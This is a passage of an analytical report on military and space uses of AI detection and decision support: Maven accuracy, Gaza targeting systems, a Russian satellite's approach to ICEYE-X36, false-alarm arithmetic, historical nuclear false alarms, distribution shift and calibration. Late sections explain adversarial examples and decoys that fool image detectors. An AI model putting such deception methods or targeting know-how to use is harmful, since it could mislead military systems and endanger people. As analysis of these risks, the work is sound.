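NATO allies also use the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS, and alliance members took part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. Kahn and colleagues name three Ukrainian systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine data from battlefield sensors, let users search it and recommend actions.

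In Gaza, Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and argue that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. If so, commanders also decided how many false alarms to tolerate when they set that threshold.

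Kahn and colleagues also report that China and Russia are experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures, but there is little good public evidence about Chinese systems comparable to Maven. In the Chinese military newspaper, Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin write that jamming, camouflage and urban cover make Maven's identifications less accurate, that its stores of secret data are a security risk, and that it can give commanders more information than they can absorb in heavy fighting. They cite no test results, but an opponent that believes these claims has a reason to invest in jammers and decoys.

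## From an unusual event to a threat warning

A merged picture can show what an object is, where it is and how it has been moving. A threat warning can add up to four claims: that something is unusual, that it is capable of harm, that someone intends harm, and that the harm is imminent. Each claim needs different evidence. The detectors described so far mainly provide evidence for the first, but a commander who sees a red symbol on a screen may infer all four.

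### Four claims about one satellite

The approach of Cosmos 2612 to ICEYE-X36 in October 2026 was unusual. Bart Hendrickx, an independent researcher of the Russian space programme, knew of no earlier encounter so close in low orbit, according to Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026). In the spring, several satellites from the same launch had already aligned their orbits with ICEYE-X36, and one, Cosmos 2614, passed within 13 kilometres of it on 29 May. The analyst Greg Gillinger, quoted in the space magazine Supercluster, said this behaviour was new but thought it might be a simple inspection.

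Analysts can also easily show that Cosmos 2612 could do harm, because any satellite that can match another's orbit can ram it. But this is also true of satellites that approach others harmlessly. American GSSAP satellites have come within ten kilometres of other satellites, and commercial companies have begun to sell inspections, as RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026) points out. Cosmos 2612's other equipment is unknown. Juliana Suess of RUSI, a British defence institute, notes in *Checkmate?* that outside observers often cannot identify a satellite's equipment. Open sources suggest that Russia can fire projectiles in orbit, but they do not suggest that this satellite can.

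Intention is much harder to judge. The table compares what is known about the approach with three possible purposes.

| Observation | Inspection | Servicing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the target's orbit | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Stayed within 1 km for 14.6 hours | Expected | Expected | Possible, but longer than an attack needs |
| No sign that the owner agreed | Possible | Very unlikely | Expected |
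| Left with no sign of contact | Expected | Very unlikely | Possible for a rehearsal or electronic interference |

The behaviour in the first row would be the same for all three purposes, so it cannot distinguish them. The third row can rule out servicing, but only with information from outside the orbital data. ICEYE-X36 did not move out of the way, but Buitrago Montenegro notes that its operator might have been unaware of the approach, unable to respond, or willing to accept it.

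Writing after the spring manoeuvres, Suess also relied mostly on context. She thought a photographic inspection unlikely, because the capabilities of a commercial satellite are public. She doubted that intimidation alone would justify using so much fuel. She thought the most likely aim was to intercept or jam the satellite's data, since Ukraine's defence ministry says that 38 percent of ICEYE data contributed directly to strikes. She thought destruction unlikely, because no country has destroyed another's satellite.

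US officials made two different claims about the October approach. Thomas DiNanno, an undersecretary of state, called it "consistent with on-orbit weapons operations", as Wilkins (2026) reported in *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"*. Russia rejected the accusation. The approach was as consistent with an inspection as with a weapons operation, so it does not favour either explanation. Officials also called the move "deliberately reckless", according to Eckel's *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*. This charge is much easier to support because it requires only that Russia accepted the risk of a collision. A source in Eckel's *Star Wars* saw "potential hostile intent" but thought that calmer people would read the approach as a signal.

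In 2024, SatNews described Agatha, a program meant to infer the intentions behind satellites' behaviour, which Slingshot Aerospace built with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Agatha uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with observed behaviour and searches for a goal that would explain it. But a satellite sent to inspect another and one sent to attack it would both match the target's orbit, approach slowly and hold position, so the method cannot distinguish them until they start to behave differently. Slingshot trained Agatha on simulated data covering more than 60 years of satellite activity. In a demonstration on real commercial constellations, it found satellites that were unusual but harmless. This supports using Agatha to detect unusual behaviour, but not to infer hostile intent.

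The fourth claim, that harm is imminent, depends partly on distance and speed. At its closest, Cosmos 2612 was moving at about 0.08 metres per second relative to ICEYE-X36, a speed at which it would have needed three and a half hours to cover a kilometre. A burn of ten metres per second would have cut this to less than two minutes, and the satellite's burns since May had already totalled at least 174 metres per second. It could have struck at almost any time during the 14.6 hours it spent within a kilometre, and public orbital data would have shown nothing until afterwards.

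The satellite observer Marco Langbroek thought that Cosmos 2612's manoeuvre on 18 October could be either a retreat or the start of a new approach, as David (2026) reported in *Russia's "Cat-and-Mouse" Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite*. Two days later Cosmos 2612 was about 480 kilometres away, and it stayed at roughly that distance for the next week.

On the evening of 17 October, an accurate warning would have described the approach as highly unusual, able to cause a collision within minutes, and of unknown purpose, which is a "Concern" in US Space Command's terms.

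### A thousand false alarms for five approaches

Analysts already knew which two satellites to watch in October, but a system that screens the whole catalogue has to find such pairs among many harmless ones. Suppose it examines 100,000 pairs, five of which are real approaches, and catches all five. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless pairs, so only about 0.5 percent of its alerts would be real.

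| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 3,600 | 0.14% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5% |
| 0.005% | 5 | 50% |

A small test cannot show that a detector is good enough for this job. PairWatch, the detector that compares two satellites' motion, raised no false alarms in 82 harmless test cases (excluding TanDEM-X), but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6 percent. At that rate, the chance of no false alarms in 82 independent cases would be 0.964^82, or about 5 percent, the usual cut-off in statistics. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. By that rule, showing that the rate is below 0.005 percent would take about 60,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

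Kwon and Yoon nevertheless write that PairWatch has a threshold that would raise no false alarms in a scan of 60,000 pairs. Their test included only 82 cases that were not real approaches, too few to rule out more than 2,000 false alarms in such a scan. They also report that about 92 percent of its flags were correct at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. That figure depends on the mix of cases in the test, where 11 of 93 were real approaches. If only five in 100,000 were real, about 0.5 percent of the flags would be correct at the same false-alarm rate.

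A detector like this can still produce a useful shortlist. It would reduce 100,000 pairs to about 1,000, which one analyst could check in about two weeks at five minutes each. A second test with the same false-alarm rate and independent errors would leave about ten false alarms alongside the five real approaches. The second test would need new information, such as a photograph or the owner's flight plan, not just the same TLEs.

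Buitrago Montenegro's method has not been tried on this scale either. His only real controls were two earlier passes by the same pair of satellites, and he writes that they are too few to estimate how often the method would wrongly report an induced approach. He proposes running it on a large sample of unrelated pairs.

All these figures are for approaches, and an approach is seldom an attack. If no country has yet destroyed another's satellite, there is also no past rate for estimating the probability of an attack before taking an alert into account.

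### Russian satellites before the invasion of Ukraine

A warning might also come from a change in many satellites at once. Kurtenbach and colleagues used their models of 2,544 Russian objects to check whether such a change preceded Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The table shows the share of observations that the models flagged as anomalies.

| Period | Observations flagged |
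|---|---|
| 24 February to 23 August 2021 | 0.19% |
| 24 August 2021 to 24 February 2022 | 3.01% |
| The two years after the invasion | 27.83% |

The share of flagged observations rose about 15-fold in the six months before the invasion. The 176 percent increase mentioned earlier understates the change because it was calculated by dividing the difference between the two rates by their average. Kurtenbach and colleagues conclude that such patterns could help warn of future wars.

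The dates suggest a simpler explanation. The models were trained on data up to 23 August 2021, so the first period lies inside the training data and the second begins the day after it ends. Models usually reconstruct data they have trained on better than new data. The monthly count of anomalies jumped from 671 in August to 4,297 in September, the first full month of new data.

Orbits also change without maneuvers, because air drag lowers them and the Earth's uneven gravity slowly rotates them. A model trained on old data therefore tends to fit less well over time, which would explain why the rate kept rising for two years after the invasion. Solar activity, which expands the upper atmosphere and increases drag, was also rising during that period.

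SAMSAT 218D, a small educational satellite built by a university in Samara, seems to fit this explanation. It accounted for most of the anomalies flagged in the "technology applications" category. Its number of orbits per day rose rapidly until early March 2022, as it would for a satellite about to fall back to Earth. Kurtenbach and colleagues present it as an example of how their method can find objects worth investigating.

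They also report a statistical test in which the probability of such a large difference arising by chance was effectively zero. The test treats 1.7 million observations as independent, although many are successive readings of the same orbit. It can show that the rate changed, but not that preparations for war caused the change.

The method needed no later data for training, so analysts could have run it in autumn 2021 and would have seen the jump about five months before the invasion. But they could not have told whether it came from preparations for war or from models going out of date, and they had no established threshold for raising an alarm and no indication of when an attack might come. Kurtenbach and colleagues chose their periods knowing the date of the invasion.

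Researchers could check the result by training the same models on data that ends in August of earlier years. If anomalies jump every September, the jump in 2021 was not a warning. They could also compare working satellites with dead ones, and Russian satellites with those of other countries. Kurtenbach and colleagues suggest studying large military exercises, which would provide more cases than wars do.

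### Detecting a missile launch

A missile launch is much easier to detect. Infrared satellites in geosynchronous orbit can pick up a large rocket's exhaust, usually within about a minute, once the rocket has risen above any thick cloud. The sensors use wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb strongly, so the lower atmosphere blocks most of the heat radiated by the ground and the exhaust stands out against a dark background.

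Software removes the steady background, links bright points in successive images into a track, and compares its shape and changing brightness with those of known rockets. The engines of an intercontinental missile burn for about three to five minutes. By the time they stop, the software can estimate the missile's speed and direction well enough to predict roughly where the warhead will land. The full flight takes about half an hour, but a missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in 10 to 15 minutes.

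Ground radars detect the missile later, when it rises above their horizon. They use reflected radio waves instead of heat, so a cloud or fire that causes a false alarm on the satellite should not cause one on the radar. The US military calls confirmation by two different types of sensor "dual phenomenology".

Machine learning is well suited to deciding whether a hot spot is a rocket, a forest fire, a gas flare or sunlight on a cloud, because developers have many real examples to train models on. These include hundreds of space launches a year, missile tests, and missiles fired in Ukraine and the Middle East. Models could also help track hypersonic gliders, which are dimmer than a rocket's exhaust and harder to predict because they can turn after the engine stops. Governments publish very little about how well such models perform or how much operators rely on them.

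No such collection exists for nuclear attacks. Engineers can test whether a model recognises a launch and identifies the type of missile, but they can only use simulations to test whether it recognises the start of a nuclear war.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD (the US-Canadian air defence command), the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber force showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though without the president. The data had come from an exercise scenario that somehow entered the live system. All the screens displayed this same input, so their agreement did not independently confirm an attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert within minutes.

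On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had been in service for about a year reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars later detected nothing. The usual explanation is that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

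Bayes' rule can show how much the context and the second sensor each contributed. In this invented example, the satellites would detect any real attack, and they raise a false alarm about once every 500 days. A report of only five missiles is 10 times less likely in a real attack than in a false alarm, and the radars detecting nothing is 20 times less likely.

| Probability of a real attack | Ordinary day | Acute crisis |
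|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0.01% | 1% |
| After the satellite alarm | 5% | 83% |
| After noting that there are only five missiles | 0.5% | 33% |
| After the radars find nothing | 0.03% | 2% |

After the same alarm, an attack is still unlikely on an ordinary day but probable in a crisis. The number of missiles was available at once, but radar confirmation took time. In the crisis case, an officer who had to decide before the radars could detect anything would have had to act on a one-in-three probability of attack.

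On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a research rocket rising off the coast of Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. The rocket had been launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the flight in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. Further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to responding.

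A modern classifier might have prevented the alarm in 1983 if its training data had included similar reflections, although a new satellite system would have had few examples of them. It would not have helped in 1979, because the exercise data was designed to look like an attack. In 1995 it would probably have correctly identified a large rocket climbing, but it would not have supplied the missing information, which was Norway's message.

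People can also fail to act on a real detection. Two days before a Chinese surveillance balloon entered US airspace in January 2023, the government reported that it was coming, but nobody marked the report as urgent. In *Decision Support Systems for Critical Space Infrastructure Assets*, Brown, Ciesielski and Chand (2023) use this case to argue for software that combines data from different agencies and estimates the probability of each outcome, though they do not test such software. They point out that searching several systems by hand is slow and that analysts reach different results. A more sensitive system might have marked the balloon report as urgent, but it would also have marked more harmless reports.

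### Choosing where to look and what to do

Planning begins with deciding what more information to collect. Space Systems Command has tested a program called Machina that helps operators direct sensors in orbit. An operator types in a problem, instead of telling a particular sensor to look at a particular object, and the program proposes a combination of sensors. SatNews reported in 2024 that some units were already using it in real operations, although it was still experimental.

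Such a program has to select the most useful observation. For Cosmos 2612, another radar measurement of its orbit would have added little, since every explanation predicted the same path. A close photograph of its equipment or a recording of its radio emissions would have been more useful. If a program directs sensors mainly towards objects it has already flagged as suspicious, it will collect less evidence about other objects and may miss a threat among them.

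Language models could help analysts think of other explanations. Stanford Space Law Society's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Empower Intelligence Analysis in the Space Domain*, by Space Force officer Marquay Edmondson, proposes using them to generate hypotheses, argue an adversary's side and explore unlikely but serious events. It suggests pairing the models with Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of one event depends on others. The network would do the calculations and the language model would explain the results. But someone would still have to supply the probabilities, and those for a first attack in orbit would be guesses.

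Those guesses can decide which course of action software ranks first. Suppose losing a satellite would cost 100 units, and moving it would prevent the loss but cost 4 in fuel and missed images. Moving is worthwhile if

probability of attack × 100 > 4

or in other words, if the chance of an attack is above 4 percent. At 3 percent the software would recommend staying, and at 5 percent it would recommend moving, although no analyst could reliably tell those two probabilities apart. It would be more useful to show the 4 percent threshold itself, so that a commander can judge whether the danger is clearly above or below it.

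An adversary could also exploit such a rule. Suess suggests that part of Russia's aim may have been to frighten the operator into moving ICEYE-X36, which would have used up scarce fuel and changed the area it covered. If Russia knew what would trigger a recommendation to move, it could approach repeatedly until the satellite ran out of fuel.

AI can play the adversary in training. *Slingshot to embed AI agent in US Space Force space warfare training* (Oxford, 2026) reports that Slingshot has a $27 million contract to add an AI agent called TALOS to the Space Force's exercises over 18 months. TALOS learns by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which a model learns from past operations to choose the action that the real operator took in each situation. This should make it more realistic than an opponent that follows a script.

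Slingshot also describes TALOS as adaptive, and the Space Force's training command has tested it as an unpredictable opponent. But cloning alone teaches a model to repeat tactics in its data, and the model may act strangely in situations the data does not cover. Trainees who practise against it could learn to expect Russia or China to behave as they did in the past. Oxford's account relies largely on the company and gives no results showing that trainees made better decisions afterwards.

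### Whether faster warning makes a crisis safer

Faster warning can give a leader more time to think. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Detecting it takes two minutes, assessing the warning takes five, and sending and carrying out an order takes another five, which leaves 18 minutes for a decision. If software cuts the assessment to one minute, the leader has 22 minutes. If the missile arrives in 12 minutes, the leader has four minutes to decide with the software and none without it.

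Reliable warning could also make a first strike less attractive. A government that expects to detect an attack in time has less reason to strike first out of fear, and its opponent has less hope of surprising it. Early warning also gives a satellite operator time to ask the other side for an explanation, publish images or prepare to move the satellite.

The opposing argument is that commanders may use the time machine learning saves them to act sooner instead of thinking for longer. If one country can assess a warning and respond within minutes, its rival may fear being too slow and automate more of its own process, let junior officers decide, or lower its alarm thresholds, which would produce more false alarms. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons do not guarantee that they will have enough time to think.

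A crisis also makes warnings less reliable. Forces on both sides move in unusual ways, so harmless activity sets off anomaly detectors more often, and people are more likely to believe that an attack is coming. If one country moves its satellites as a precaution, the other's software might flag this as preparation for an attack. The second country might then take precautions that trigger alarms in the first. People have less chance to interrupt this cycle when both sides react quickly.

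The historical cases support using the saved time to check an alarm. In 1979 officers needed a few minutes to contact the sensor sites, and in 1995 the radar crew needed a few more minutes of tracking. A faster first alarm would have helped only if everyone had still waited for those checks. Software could do part of the checking by retrieving the original sensor data, searching for launch notices and showing which independent sensors have not yet reported.

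Analysts often have more time to investigate an event in orbit. Cosmos 2612 matched its target's orbital plane five months before the closest approach and began its final series of manoeuvres 18 days before. Until the satellite was within a few kilometres of its target, taking a few hours to find out what it carried, or to ask Moscow what it was for, would have done little harm.

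## Misclassification: how the models get it wrong

Misclassification means giving an object or event the wrong label. The error can start in the model or elsewhere, and the table gives an example for each source.

| Where the error starts | Example | Would a better model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Ocean spray lands on a drone boat's only lens, and the software loses track of a ship | Hardly, but a second lens might |
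| Training labels | Military volunteers label Maven's early drone video inconsistently | No, the developers need better labels |
| Change of conditions | Models that work in the desert fail against the green background of the Philippines | Yes, if its training covers the new conditions |
| Deliberate deception | An algorithm marks an inflatable tank as a tank | Only if the sensor records some difference |
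| Outdated record | A database reportedly still lists a school in Minab as a military site | No, someone has to update the record |

In an interview with The Wire China, Katrina Manson, who published a book on Maven in 2026, described the spray, the volunteers and the failure in the Philippines. Some volunteers got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images they were meant to label. The project then tried several commercial labelling companies, with varying success.

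A correct label can also lead to a wrong conclusion. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the men inside and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but an overhead image contains almost no evidence about who is inside.

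### Maven's reported accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps (*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*). Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

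Neither account explains what counted as correct. The 60 percent could be recall or precision, and a detector can do well on one and badly on the other.

A model that is less accurate than an analyst can still find more targets, because it can search more images. Suppose 10,000 images contain 100 tanks, spread evenly, and the analysts have time for 2,000 images. Those images contain 20 tanks, and if the analysts find 84 percent of them, they find about 17. A model that searches every image and finds 60 percent of the tanks finds 60. Maven's developers told Manson something similar, and Manson also learned that they had struggled to test their algorithms because they had no baseline for human accuracy. The argument depends on how many false alarms people have to check, which the 60 percent figure doesn't measure.

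Most of the other publicly available figures come from Manson's reporting, either in The Wire China or in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of her book. The earliest is from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

| Setting | Reported accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, drone video, a week into combat trials | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
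| Somalia, drone video, early use | Under 50% of detections correct | Kraus |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10 to 30% | The Wire China |

These figures do not form a trend, because the places, sensors and probably the scoring rules differ. The Middle East and Somalia figures both date from Maven's first deployments, yet one is a success and the other a failure.

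In Ukraine the models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage. The US military collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the models. The scores then began to recover. Manson reported these numbers in 2026, but they describe models from four years earlier.

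The most recent evidence concerns ships. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and that by the summer of 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. She told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. Officials have mostly publicised gains in speed. For example, the NGA's director described an exercise in which one targeting cell's work fell from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). The models have changed since 2024, so that year's percentages are best read as a record of past performance, and the public has no comparable score for the current models.

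### When conditions change

Maven's failures in the Philippines and Ukraine are examples of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. If every tank in the training images stands on sand, the model may partly learn to recognise sand, much as Shaya's radar network learned to recognise the ground around the vehicles.

Small differences between the training videos and a new location can matter too. General Jack Shanahan, then Maven's director, told reporters in the project's first year that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that the videos had not shown. He considered the first five days of a deployment essential for adjusting the algorithm, according to IBTimes UK.

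Researchers distinguish two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the image changes but the correct answer does not, as when a familiar tank appears in snow. Semantic shift involves a new kind of object, such as a new type of tank, which may not be on the model's list of possible answers. Detectors that accept typed descriptions avoid the fixed list, but they do poorly on aerial images. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), the best detector had an F1 score of 0.53 on the easiest of four image collections. Scores dropped sharply on collections with more varied object sizes and more specific classes.

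The EarthShift benchmark measures how well satellite-image models perform on unfamiliar data by pairing datasets from different regions, sensors, periods and sources (*Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals*, 2026). *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent on the unfamiliar half of each pair. Models pretrained on satellite images lost as much performance as models pretrained on ordinary photographs.

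Detectors can do worse when the viewpoint or season changes. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that Cascade R-CNN, a standard detector, lost half its performance when researchers moved it from ground-level photographs to drone images. Some of that loss may occur because people look much smaller from a drone, which makes them harder for any detector to find, even one familiar with drone images. In *Reliable Detection of Minute Targets in High-Resolution Aerial Imagery across Temporal Shifts* (2025), a detector for farmland scored a mean average precision of 0.89 on its main test set but did worse on images from a date when algae and a different water level obscured the scene.

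The buildings, plants, light and camera angle usually all change in a new region, so if a model scores lower there, it is unclear which change was responsible. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticizes existing test collections for this. Lehmann and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the scenes the same and adding artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. They tested how well 16 networks could name the type of scene in four collections of satellite and aerial images. The table gives the average accuracy on clean images and at the middle and worst of five levels of severity.

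| Percent of scenes named correctly | Clean | Middle grade | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84 | 34 | 15 |
| Sensor noise | 84 | 15 | 8 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 66 | 47 |

At the worst grade, cloud covers the whole image, so no model could be expected to do well. The middle grade is more worrying because an analyst might still consider the image usable. *REOBench* (2025) also found that satellite-image models performed worse under twelve kinds of image damage, though how much worse depended on the model and the task.

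### What a score of 0.9 should mean

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, 90 percent of detections with a score of 0.9 should be correct. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. One that is right only 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated if it scores every answer 0.6, though those scores would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

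To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar scores and calculate:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a detector produces 200 detections. Half have a score of 0.9, but only 60 percent of those are correct. The other half have a score of 0.6, and 55 percent of those are correct. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.175.

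Scores are least reliable on unfamiliar objects. Many classifiers first calculate a raw number for each class, then convert the numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a class = e^(its raw number) ÷ sum of e^(raw number) over all classes

If the raw numbers are 4 for "tank", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus", the probability of "tank" is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 94 percent. A combine harvester whose shape produced the same three numbers would also be classified as "tank, 94 percent", because the probabilities only compare the classes on the list and do not measure whether the object belongs to any of them.

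In 2021, the US Air Force tested an experimental target recogniser that engineers had trained on data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When they gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. An operator relying on those scores would have greatly underestimated the error rate. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, found the confidence more worrying than the low accuracy and blamed the training data.

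Almost all of Lehmann and colleagues' networks also became overconfident on cloudy images. The networks' average calibration error was below 0.04 on clean images. At the middle grade of cloud, it rose to 0.40 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and to 0.24 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that pretraining on satellite images makes a network insensitive to disturbances. When cloud covers part of a scene, the network's internal representation of the image and its confidence both change little. They present this as a hypothesis because they found only a correlation and because one network, Panopticon, does not fit. Its representation also changed little, but it was the least overconfident of all. They also trained only a simple final layer on top of each network, so full retraining might give different results.

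Buyers would struggle to learn about such problems from published research. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on satellite-image models, and none reported a measure of calibration.

### Camouflage, decoys and altered images

Camouflage makes a detector miss real targets, which lowers recall. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones for the front line. He told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

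Livingstone writes that the Pentagon's figures for Maven support Matviyuk's estimate, but those figures do not isolate camouflage, and the lowest one concerns weather and visibility. Matviyuk's estimate is an experienced developer's impression, based on drones that fly much closer to their targets than satellites do. Still, it fits the general problem that camouflage removes the outlines and contrasts a detector relies on. Armies also keep changing their camouflage, so training images may not show the nets currently in use.

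Concealment that works against people may not work against a model. During one early US raid, according to Kraus, an algorithm detected someone in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Decoys do the opposite, making a detector flag things that are not targets, which lowers its precision. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open at an Army base, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. (OODA Loop's account of a 2020 exercise mentions a decommissioned tank instead.) The detection counted as a success because the inflatable was the intended target. If an enemy had put it there as a decoy, the same detection would have been a false alarm and could have wasted a missile.

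An attacker can alter an image specifically to fool a model. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and an attacker with a copy of the network can use similar mathematics to find changes to an image that increase those errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) describes a network that labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence after a change too slight for people to notice.

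Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that this also works with solid objects. They printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern calculated to fool the network and took 100 photographs of it from different positions. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 of them and as a turtle in only two.

Both experiments used everyday photographs and networks whose inner workings the researchers could examine. An army would rarely have a copy of its enemy's detector, although an image that fools one network sometimes fools another. In a satellite image, any pattern finer than a pixel also blurs into an average colour. Ordinary camouflage nets and inflatable decoys are therefore probably the greater problem at present. Altered inputs would matter more if an intruder could change the image files directly, because the atmosphere and the camera could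 not then distort the changes.

### Retraining and recalibration

Retraining on images from the new conditions is the most direct remedy for distribution shift. Manson told Bateman that officers in Ukraine asked companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, but in The Wire China she stressed that the recovery took time. This delay is a problem because armies most need accurate detectors in the first days of a war, when they have few images of it to train on.

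Collecting more data in advance helps only to a limited extent. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested many models on ordinary photographs and found that larger training sets were the only approach with broad benefits. The gains were small and inconsistent, and even 1,000 times more data fell far short of closing the gap. Techniques that protected models against artificial image damage did little for real changes. The study is old, but EarthShift's results suggest that the problem remains. They also give reason for some caution about Lehmann and colleagues' cloud figures, since a model that copes with simulated cloud may still fail under real cloud.

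Testing on a wider range of data can prevent a bad choice of model, though it does not improve the model itself. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 networks on clean images and again at the middle grade of cloud, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The agreement was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for calibration. A buyer who chose the best-calibrated network on clean images would therefore have known almost nothing about which network was best calibrated under cloud. According to MeriTalk, NGA's accreditation process now includes formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card" that summarizes a model's properties. Such a card would be most useful if it gave separate results for each region, season and sensor.

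Developers can also try to correct the scores, usually by temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by the same constant before converting them into probabilities. With a constant of 2, the raw numbers in the earlier example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "tank" falls from 94 to 74 percent. The ranking of the classes stays the same. Developers choose the constant that gives the best scores on a set of labelled images. These are normally clean, so the constant does not account for later changes in the images. At the middle grade of cloud, temperature scaling left the calibration error of the satellite-pretrained networks at 0.40.

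Lehmann and colleagues tried two other methods. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained final layers reduced the error somewhat at the middle grade of cloud, but increased it for one network at the highest grade. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

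### Abstaining and detecting unfamiliar images

A model can leave an image to an analyst when its confidence score is low. This works on clean images because wrong answers tend to have lower scores. Suppose a model classifies 840 of 1,000 scenes correctly and passes its 100 least confident answers to an analyst. If all 100 are wrong, the model is right on 840 of the remaining 900 scenes, or 93 percent, compared with 84 percent of the full set.

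Under the middle grade of cloud, the model gave 340 correct answers, and withholding 100 answers would raise accuracy only to 38 percent even if all 100 were wrong. The model would have to abstain far more often, but its overconfident scores prevent that. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, setting aside the least confident tenth of answers helped less as the images got worse, and eventually did not help at all. For the most overconfident networks, accuracy on the remaining answers was slightly lower than on the full set.

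Another approach checks whether the image resembles the training data instead of using the confidence score. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) presents TARDIS, a method that does this using the network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute before the final output. In one test, the model trained on the western half of a European image collection, and TARDIS had to recognise images from the eastern half as unfamiliar. In another, the training data left out one of ten land types. This approach seems more promising than relying on confidence, since activations can change even when the score does not. But it may work less well on Lehmann and colleagues' satellite-pretrained networks, because their internal representations changed so little.

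Such a check can examine one image at a time or a whole batch. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared the two and found that batch methods generally detected shifts better, while single-image methods were faster but only modestly effective. Batches help because averaging reduces the normal variation between images. Suppose image brightness normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 units, and a new camera adds 5. In a single image, that change is half a standard deviation, which is unremarkable. The average of 100 images has a standard deviation of only 1, so the same change is five standard deviations and easy to detect.

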